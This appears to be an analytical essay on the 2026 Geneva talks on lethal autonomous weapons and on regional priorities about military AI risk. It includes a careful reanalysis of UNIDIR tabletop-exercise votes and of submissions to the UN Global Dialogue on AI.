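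The experts finished on 5 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed a text defining these weapons, a first step towards possible treaty talks. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the same document heavily watered down. Løvold works for Lex International, an organisation concerned with the laws of war, and plainly wants a treaty. Both descriptions can be true, since getting every military power to accept a definition is likely to require weakening it a good deal.

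### Geneva, 16–21 November 2026

Russia objected to the European Union's speaking rights on the first morning of the conference and blocked the agenda. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that the members never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and spent the whole week in informal session.

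Consensus therefore let one state block a regional group from speaking, as well as block the final text. Rauf thinks many delegations, though he gives no count, increasingly regard the EU as disruptive and hypocritical in arms control meetings because it speaks forcefully about Ukraine and says comparatively little about Gaza or the attacks on Iran. Still, groups that speak frequently do attract procedural attacks, and a group whose right to speak can be challenged should have a member state ready to read its statement instead.

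Supporters of a treaty were well organised. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, according to the legal news service Jurist. A protocol is a separate agreement under the CCW that binds only the states that accept it, and the convention already has five. Three of the seven states had joined the Belén Communiqué and three are EU members. None is African or Asian, so the Freetown and Manila meetings had not produced a government willing to lead in Geneva, at least not in this group.

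The main proposal was to negotiate a protocol by 2028. A clear majority backed it early in the week, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Pakistan told the conference on Tuesday that it faced a decision that "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". The UN Secretary-General also asked members in a video message to move towards a binding instrument.

Halfway through, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more loosely, as states "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument, and a government that is open to negotiating may still reject the result. But press reports give about the same number, so it is a reasonable measure of how many states would have voted for negotiations. If all 98 were parties to the convention, they made up just over three-quarters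 of its members.

#### What the opponents wanted

The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons, and pointed to an earlier paper in which it had asked the experts to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reported that Israel also opposed binding rules.

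Russia's argument that existing law is enough has some merit. Armed forces must already distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. The majority replied that states wrote those rules for human decision-makers, and that the rules do not settle how much a commander must know about a machine's next target. It is also hard to see why governments that consider existing law sufficient would object so strongly to writing it into a protocol. The governments opposing a protocol are probably more worried that it would restrict weapons they are already building and, in Russia's case, using.

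#### How the text shrank

Løvold's account makes it possible to follow the decision almost hour by hour.

| Time | Wording on the table |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | All the operative parts in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
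| Friday night | First a protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Square brackets mark words that at least one delegation has not accepted. By Thursday, brackets enclosed all the wording that would have made the proposal a decision.

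The Belén signatories had asked for negotiation, a binding instrument, and prohibitions and regulations. All three were still in the proposal at the start of the week. The binding status was removed on Friday night. The references to negotiation and to prohibitions and regulations were removed in the ninety minutes before the final wording, reportedly because Russia would not accept those words.

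The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. Its members will decide only at the end whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and they will again need consensus. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a release in which Switzerland's foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward". The ministry was judging its own diplomat's work, since the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni had chaired the conference. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

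A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse", which seems about right. The alternative wording that appeared on Thursday, "consider and formulate", comes from the 2023 mandate, so under it the experts would have had to repeat the work they had just finished. The new mandate is for them to produce an instrument instead of a set of elements for one. This is some progress, but very little for three years of work, and the most important question is no closer to being settled than it was in 2023.

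### Why the majority lost

The veto only partly explains why the treaty's supporters made nearly all the concessions. They also had more to lose as time ran out. If the conference had ended without agreement, the United States and Russia would have remained free to develop these weapons. The supporters would have lost the expert group, whose mandate was ending, and with it their only forum for negotiating with the main military powers.

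Those concessions achieved little. Those making them hoped each weaker version would be the last one needed, but an objector who sees the other side give way has good reason to wait for the next offer. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing agreement to negotiations of any kind. Whether or not this was true, it is an effective position in late-night talks, because nobody in the room can bargain with a ministry that isn't there.

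If the Geneva talks had allowed voting, the 98 supporters could have ended the argument by calling a vote, as African governments did with Russia's amendment to the Pact for the Future in 2024. But the talks required consensus, so a single state could still block agreement even after the number of supporters grew from 42 to 98. Russia has shown in several UN votes that it is willing to be isolated.

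Consensus also hides how many governments oppose a text, because once Russia had refused a word, no other government needed to. Løvold holds the United States equally responsible and describes both countries as gradually weakening the text, but the objections reported from the last hours are Russian. The outcome does not show whether the United States would have blocked the 2:00 version by itself, so supporters of a treaty cannot tell whether they need to persuade one reluctant power or two.

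### Whether to move to a forum that votes

Løvold concludes that states serious about regulating autonomous weapons will have to do it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). There are two main routes. The General Assembly could call a negotiating conference in which a two-thirds majority can adopt a treaty. Or a few governments could start a separate process open to any state that shares the aim, as Norway did in 2007 after CCW members had failed to agree on cluster munitions. That process, known as the Oslo Process, produced a treaty in little more than a year.

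A General Assembly resolution to start negotiations would probably get enough votes. Abstentions do not count towards the two-thirds majority, so 98 yes votes would pass it against up to 49 no votes, and no resolution on autonomous weapons has drawn more than six no votes. More than 60 states outside the CCW could also take part, including most of those the Port of Spain declaration was meant to represent. But some of the 163 governments that supported the 2026 resolution would hesitate to vote for a negotiation that the United States opposes. Even the 42 states in Brazil's statement had said they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW".

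The Arms Trade Treaty is the best precedent for moving a text that lacks consensus to a vote. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus in March 2013, and within a week the General Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined seven years later, which shows that a treaty can gain a major power after its adoption.

The usual objection is that a treaty without the main military powers would change little. This objection is stronger for autonomous weapons than it was for cluster munitions. Armies could give up cluster munitions without redesigning how they fight, but drones now dominate the war in Ukraine, and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has called them "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation". Most still have a human operator, but greater autonomy is the obvious next step when the enemy jams the radio link. Few governments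 will renounce autonomous weapons if a hostile neighbour does not.

Recent experience with the older treaties supports the sceptics, because states that feel in danger will leave a treaty as well as refuse to join one. Russia and Ukraine never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and both have used the weapons heavily since 2022. Lithuania left that treaty in 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, all citing the threat from Russia.

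Such a treaty could still be useful. Its members would have to change their own purchases, training and exports, and arms companies that sell to them would have a commercial reason to build in human control. That would help most in regions where governments worry more about what armed groups can buy than about a war with Russia. But China, Iran, Israel and Türkiye all export military drones, and all four abstained in 2023. A treaty without these exporters, the United States and Russia would do little to keep autonomous weapons out of the Sahel or the Caribbean, the main thing many of the regional signatories wanted from it.

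Rauf expects the choice to depend on whether the next two years in Geneva produce anything meaningful and, if they do not, whether the majority has the political will to leave. Waiting until the end of 2028 would repeat the mistake of November 2026, when the supporters of a treaty had no other forum ready and everybody knew it. They would have a stronger bargaining position if they prepared the alternative now, by drafting a General Assembly mandate and asking governments privately whether they would vote for it. Objectors who blocked a protocol in Geneva would then risk a treaty written without their help.

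Regional groups could do much of this work. The three joint texts commit their signatories to supporting a treaty but set no date by which they will stop waiting for consensus. If Latin American, Caribbean and West African governments agreed on such a date at their next meetings, they would secure up to 48 votes for another forum before the expert group's mandate runs out.

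## What consultations show about differing priorities on AI risk

Groups of states ask for different things in AI negotiations partly because their members worry about different dangers. Officials described those worries at the five regional consultations on military AI in 2025. A year later, governments, companies and campaigners told the UN in writing which themes the Global Dialogue should treat as urgent. Both show real differences in priorities, but the numbers are easy to overinterpret.

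### Regional risks and local conditions

Officials in all five regions listed much the same dangers from military AI but ranked them differently. Afina reports that African states focused on armed groups acquiring AI, that a number of states in West Asia and the Middle East focused on AI and nuclear weapons, and that many states in Latin America and the Caribbean wanted international discussions to deal mainly with risks and how to prevent them.

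Many African governments are fighting insurgents rather than other states. Participants at the African meeting reported that armed groups already use AI for logistics, financing, combat and disinformation. They also worried about AI-assisted hacking and about small projectiles that can find and follow a target on their own. Researchers and campaigners added that some of the harm would reach local communities indirectly, and wanted governance to start from the harm done to the most vulnerable communities.

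The proposed remedies included end-user agreements (in which a buyer promises not to pass a system on), technical means of tracing systems, and licences based on risk. These should work better for drones than for software, because anyone can copy an open model, which its developer has released for free. Participants recognised that open models are especially valuable to poorer countries. An African government may therefore want its ministries to use them but fear that insurgents will too.

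In West Asia and the Middle East, participants feared that AI would speed up a conventional conflict until one side used nuclear weapons. If software recommends targets within seconds, commanders have less time to find out whether an attack was a mistake. They were also concerned about AI in the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and carry orders, since an enemy could corrupt the data in advance without anyone noticing. Participants wanted neutral places to talk and measures to build confidence between rivals.

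The time and place of the meeting probably strengthened this concern. Officials met in Islamabad in June 2025, about five weeks after nuclear-armed India and Pakistan ended four days of missile and drone strikes. Participants cited recent escalation in South Asia as proof of the danger. Their list might have been different if they had met in Amman a year earlier.

Officials in Latin America and the Caribbean, where states do not fight one another, welcomed AI for logistics, recruitment, humanitarian aid, peacekeeping and the protection of civilians. Several objected to describing greater lethality as an "opportunity".

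Local conditions explain these rankings fairly well, but those conditions do not follow regional borders. Officials in every region worried about armed groups, and in Latin America the equivalent threat comes from gangs and organised crime. A Central American government may have more in common on this question with a West African one than with a neighbour that has little violence. A negotiator looking for allies on controls against armed groups therefore has reason to look beyond Africa.

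### Two meanings of "responsible AI"

Officials at the consultations used "responsible AI" in two ways that can lead to opposite decisions. Some states held that a responsible government refuses to use AI to make weapons more lethal, and that international meetings should do nothing to encourage lethal force. Others argued that, given the nature of modern warfare, a responsible government has a duty to adopt military AI, provided it does so within international law.

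Afina attributes the objection to lethality particularly to Latin American and Caribbean states but does not say who argued for a duty to adopt. European governments may have, since participants at the Geneva meeting linked the demand for rapid development of military AI to the war in Ukraine.

The case for adoption is strongest for a country under attack. Its government must protect its people from an enemy that uses AI, and refusing to use AI itself would not make that enemy's weapons less lethal. Some participants also thought AI could help soldiers obey the law, for example by distinguishing civilians from combatants or assessing whether an attack's expected civilian harm would be excessive. They added that this depends on the systems being reliable enough.

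The weakness of this argument is that nearly every government can consider itself threatened. If each one has a duty to keep up with its rivals, the result is an arms race, even though every government has acted responsibly by this standard. The opposing view avoids this problem, but it is much easier to hold in a region without wars between states. It also depends on a vague word, because a system that shoots down attacking drones uses force too, and few people would call it irresponsible.

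The disagreement is hardest to settle when AI reduces the civilian deaths from each attack but also makes attacks easier to carry out. Suppose an army kills 10 civilians in every 100 strikes. A new targeting system halves that rate but lets the army carry out 300 strikes in the same period, so it kills 15 civilians. Someone who judges each strike separately will see an improvement and may think the army has a duty to buy the system, while someone who looks at the whole war will see five more deaths.

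Both sides can endorse a summit document that calls for "responsible" AI without defining it, and then do different things at home. For this reason, states on both sides asked REAIM to clarify its long-term strategy. A delegate can reveal the difference earlier by asking others to name a lawful system they would still refuse to buy.

### UNIDIR's tabletop exercise

UNIDIR's exercise put participants in the position of buyers. They played officials of a fictional state in an escalating conflict who had two months to acquire three AI systems:

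- electronic warfare equipment to disrupt an enemy's radio, infrared and radar signals
- a swarm of stealth drones to find and track the enemy's illicit shipments
- decision-support software to help commanders decide, among other things, when to use force.

UNIDIR had defined ten assurance measures, which are conditions a buyer can set to make sure a system is lawful, reliable and secure. Participants discussed the measures in groups, then each person voted for the three they considered most important for each system. Academics, companies and campaigners took part alongside state delegations.

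The table gives each region's published percentages for electronic warfare and the number of votes each percentage probably represents. The vote numbers are inferred from the percentages and are not UNIDIR's figures.

| Measure | Africa | Asia-Pacific | West Asia and Middle East | Europe and North America | Latin America and Caribbean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular legal reviews | 18 (13.3%) | 14 (14.7%) | 2 (3.0%) | 7 (23.3%) | 3 (12.5%) |
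| Regular performance reviews | 17 (12.6%) | 18 (18.9%) | 10 (15.2%) | 4 (13.3%) | 5 (20.8%) |
| Outside review by a third party | 3 (2.2%) | 0 (0%) | 1 (1.5%) | 4 (13.3%) | 2 (8.3%) |
| Buyer's full control of maintenance | 23 (17.0%) | 5 (5.3%) | 9 (13.6%) | 1 (3.3%) | 2 (8.3%) |
| Buyer's full control of decommissioning | 3 (2.2%) | 1 (1.1%) | 1 (1.5%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Access to training data and test records | 28 (20.7%) | 15 (15.8%) | 12 (18.2%) | 2 (6.7%) | 0 (0%) |
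| Digital forensics after incidents | 5 (3.7%) | 8 (8.4%) | 12 (18.2%) | 4 (13.3%) | 2 (8.3%) |
| Supplier's responsibility for reliability | 21 (15.6%) | 18 (18.9%) | 11 (16.7%) | 4 (13.3%) | 7 (29.2%) |
| Supplier must disclose new weaknesses | 15 (11.1%) | 14 (14.7%) | 7 (10.6%) | 4 (13.3%) | 3 (12.5%) |
| Backdoor for the supplier to find weaknesses | 2 (1.5%) | 2 (2.1%) | 1 (1.5%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
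| Total votes | 135 | 95 | 66 | 30 | 24 |

#### Recovering the number of votes

Every percentage must come from a whole number of votes. The smallest nonzero figure for Europe and North America is 3.3%, which could have been rounded from anything between 3.25% and 3.35%. If it represents one vote, the total must be between 1 / 0.0335 and 1 / 0.0325, or about 29.9 and 30.8, so there were 30 votes.

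The other percentages also fit a total of 30 votes. Seven votes make 23.3%, four make 13.3% and two make 6.7%, and the votes in the column add up to 30. Repeating this for every region and system gives the smallest totals that fit.

| Region | Electronic warfare | Drone swarm | Decision support | Fewest possible voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 135 | 132 | 129 | 45 |
| Asia-Pacific | 95 | 92 | 95 | 32 |
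| West Asia and Middle East | 66 | 66 | 68 | 23 |
| Europe and North America | 30 | 32 | 31 | 11 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 24 | 24 | 27 | 9 |

The totals could be larger, since 8 votes out of 60 also make 13.3%. But if they were twice as large, every measure in every region must have received an even number of votes for all three systems, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The totals also stay nearly the same from one system to the next, as they should if the same people voted each time.

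The last column divides each region's largest total by three and rounds up. Several totals, including Asia-Pacific's 95, are not multiples of three, so some participants probably left a vote unused. If the smallest totals are right, the Latin American and Caribbean results come from about nine people, in a region with 33 UN members. One vote there changes a result on electronic warfare by about 4 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points in Africa. UNIDIR's method weights votes equally within a region, but when regions are compared, one Latin American vote counts as much as five or six African ones.

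#### A column that does not add up

The published percentages for Europe and North America on decision support add up to 93.4%. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because rounding ten figures can change their total by at most half a point. The percentages account for 29 of the 31 votes. Either two blank or invalid votes were counted in the total, or at least one percentage is wrong.

The group is so small that if two more votes were for control of maintenance, its share would rise from 3.2% to 9.7%, and the contrast with other regions would look much weaker.

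### What the votes support

The next table follows three measures across all three systems, as percentages of each region's votes.

| Measure and system | Africa | Asia-Pacific | West Asia and Middle East | Europe and North America | Latin America and Caribbean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review: electronic warfare | 2.2 | 0 | 1.5 | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| Outside review: drone swarm | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 |
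| Outside review: decision support | 2.3 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 16.1 | 11.1 |
| Control of maintenance: electronic warfare | 17.0 | 5.3 | 13.6 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Control of maintenance: drone swarm | 15.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 3.1 | 16.7 |
| Control of maintenance: decision support | 14.7 | 4.2 | 14.7 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Legal reviews: electronic warfare | 13.3 | 14.7 | 3.0 | 23.3 | 12.5 |
| Legal reviews: drone swarm | 9.8 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 15.6 | 25.0 |
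| Legal reviews: decision support | 17.1 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 16.1 | 18.5 |

The gap between Geneva and Seoul on outside review for electronic warfare rests on four votes, all from Geneva, among about 42 people, ten in Geneva and 32 in Seoul. If region made no difference, the chance that all four supporters would be in Geneva would be about 1 in 530. But ten measures and ten pairs of regions allow a hundred such comparisons for each system, so someone looking for the most striking gap would find one this unlikely about one time in six by luck alone.

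Geneva's participants again supported outside review for decision support, giving it five votes, while Seoul's much larger group gave it one. This repeated support makes a mistake or a random choice less likely. But because the same people voted both times, it shows that these participants favoured outside review and is only weak evidence of what other Europeans and North Americans prefer. For the drone swarm, Geneva's participants gave outside review only one vote.

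Support for control of maintenance was steadier across systems. It received 12% to 17% of votes for every system in Africa and in West Asia and the Middle East, and one vote per system in Europe and North America. In Latin America and the Caribbean, it received two votes, then four, then none, but such variation is to be expected in a small group.

Afina reports that participants in West Asia and the Middle East linked their preference for controlling maintenance to the region's government research agencies, which reduce the need for contractors, and to fears of interference near sensitive borders. In Europe and North America, openness to outside review may reflect how governments there work with companies. The explanation for West Asia is plausible but cannot explain the results in Africa, where control of maintenance was at least as popular and most states expect to buy their systems abroad.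 African buyers may want control because they fear depending on a foreign supplier. Many participants who asked for full control also admitted that their countries lacked the people to maintain such systems.

Some of the general findings fit the data poorly. Afina writes that access to data, control of maintenance and reliability took a substantial share of the electronic warfare votes in every region. In Europe and North America, these three of the ten measures took 7 of 30 votes, fewer than the 9 expected if people had voted at random. Afina also describes support for outside review of this equipment as low everywhere, although in Geneva it received as many votes as reliability did.

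The best evidence of agreement is the support for legal reviews of decision-support software, which received between 16.1% and 18.5% of the votes in every region. Each participant had three votes, so about half the people at each consultation chose these reviews. Participants explained that this software can directly affect how commanders apply the laws of war. Support for legal reviews of electronic warfare equipment varied much more, from 3% to 23.3%.

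The type of system could matter more than the region. For West Asia's votes on electronic warfare to match its votes on decision support, 24% of them would have to move to another measure. Only 18% would have to move to match Africa's votes on electronic warfare. The opposite was true of Africa and Asia-Pacific, whose votes differed more from each other than between the two systems. Votes on the drone swarm are harder to compare because participants in Seoul were buying sea drones and everyone else was buying aircraft.

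UNIDIR warns that the results indicate priorities expressed at the meetings, not regional positions. This warning deserves prominence because a diplomat who told a negotiation that "Asia rejects independent audits" would be relying on about 32 people, some of whom did not work for a government, choosing three items from a list of ten.

### The written submissions to the Global Dialogue

The UN received far more answers before the Global Dialogue, but they are harder to analyse because it has published few figures about them. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports the main result, which is that only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, as did AI's social, economic and cultural effects. In more than 500 submissions, respondents asked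 for the process to continue after July.

The announcement does not give the number of governments that answered, the margin between the two themes, or a ranking by region. The closest figure to a regional breakdown is from the Global Network Initiative, which put the share from Asia and Africa at more than half. This means the two regions were reasonably well represented but not over-represented, since the African and Asia-Pacific groups contain 56% of the UN's members and their countries have an even larger share of the world's population. The initiative's commentary nevertheless treats the figure as striking.

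Most groups put safety first, and more than half the submissions came from Asia and Africa. This casts doubt on the common interpretation that safety is mainly a Western concern. The clearest difference in these results is between governments and everyone else. The published results do not show whether African and European governments also differed from one another.

#### What the form measured

Respondents could select both safety and capacity-building on the form. The version that OECD (2026) completed lists seven themes and asks respondents to select at most four. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, selected both safety and capacity-building, along with AI's wider effects and compatible rules across countries.

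The order of two themes on such a form depends only on the respondents who tick one but not the other. Suppose 100 governments reply, of which 80 tick both themes, 12 tick only capacity-building and 8 tick only safety. Capacity-building comes first by 92 to 88, although four-fifths of the governments consider both urgent. The real margin may be larger, but nobody outside the UN can tell without the counts.

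The list of options also affects the result. The form listed three separate themes: safety; human rights; and transparency, accountability and oversight. Respondents worried about harm therefore had to spread their ticks across them. CCIA proposed grouping all three under the single heading of AI safety. A government could tick all three as well as capacity-building and still help capacity-building rank first.

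### A conflict over risk, or over how to become safe?

The capacity that governments ask for is often necessary for safety. A ministry without engineers cannot test a foreign AI system, so it has to trust the company selling it. Participants in the military consultations also warned that gaps in knowledge could make countries depend too heavily on AI.

Some submissions explicitly connect capacity-building with safety. CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance* describes proposals from the Tech Global Institute for regional units to audit AI and for tests in more languages. Either proposal could count as capacity-building or as safety. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Amharic, so testing it requires someone who speaks Amharic. After the Dialogue, campaigners made a similar point in the Global Network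 Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, where they ask states to build institutional and human rights capacities as well as technical ones.

Capacity-building includes computing power, start-ups and training for office workers, which governments mainly want for economic growth. A new data centre improves safety only if people use it for work such as testing. The Global Network Initiative's commentary criticises the UN for assuming that more access to AI is desirable in itself, without considering who profits or whether the technology works. The criticism is fair for some projects, but it is easier to make from a country that already has access.

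Capacity and safety conflict most clearly when safety means restricting or delaying the technology. At the General Assembly in September 2026, Pakistan backed calls to slow the development of the most advanced AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) finds that other governments outside the Western AI powers and China also wanted safer AI without a wider technological gap. Governments that want access may also support binding rules. Türkiye's president, for example, asked for a UN convention on AI.

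Countries' priorities conflict because a slowdown would affect them differently. Companies that already have powerful models could keep selling them during a pause, while a country that hoped to build its own would have to wait. Pakistan's position suggests a possible bargain, in which developing countries support limits on the most advanced systems in return for guaranteed access to existing ones. Open models are harder to bargain over, because a developer that releases a model to help a health ministry cannot keep it from an armed group.

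Governments and other respondents seem to disagree more about what makes safety possible than about whether AI is dangerous, though the ranking alone cannot prove this. The UN would learn more before the 2027 session by asking governments what they would give up, such as whether they would accept later access to a new model so that independent experts could test it first.

### How to read this kind of evidence

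Who answered each consultation should limit what readers conclude from it. State officials set out the regional priorities on military risk, a mix of officials and outsiders voted in the tabletop exercise, and civil society sent the largest share of the UN submissions. Combining these into one "African view" or "Latin American view" would mix different groups' answers to different questions. Officials who attend a meeting on military AI are also likely to care more about the subject than colleagues who do not.

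Asking participants to choose only a few measures helps reveal their priorities but can make support for the other measures look weaker than it is. Some participants in the tabletop exercise said that they did not necessarily consider a measure unimportant because they had left it out of their top three. Which measures are on the list matters as much as how many participants can choose. None of UNIDIR's ten measures concerned armed groups, nuclear escalation or limits on lethal force, so the votes are not evidence for or against the regional priorities that officials had described.

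A difference between regions also means less if people within each region disagree just as much. Control of maintenance was one of the most distinctive African preferences, yet only about half of the African participants chose it for electronic warfare. A supplier negotiating with one African government should therefore not assume that government shares the preference.

A government's statements about risk are more convincing when its votes and purchases agree with them. Latin American and Caribbean states have been fairly consistent, since none of them opposed the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons or abstained. Pakistan hosted the consultation at which states expressed deep concern about AI and nuclear weapons, but later that year it joined the other nuclear-armed states in not supporting Mexico's resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. It may have objected to the wording, but its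 vote is a better guide than the meeting to what it would accept in a treaty.

Arms purchases can also show what a government means by a widely shared concern. Mali and Niger have both bought Turkish armed drones to fight insurgents, and both voted against the 2023 resolution. A government that fears armed groups may want to keep advanced weapons away from them, or to have better weapons itself. Only the first aim makes it likely to support new restrictions.
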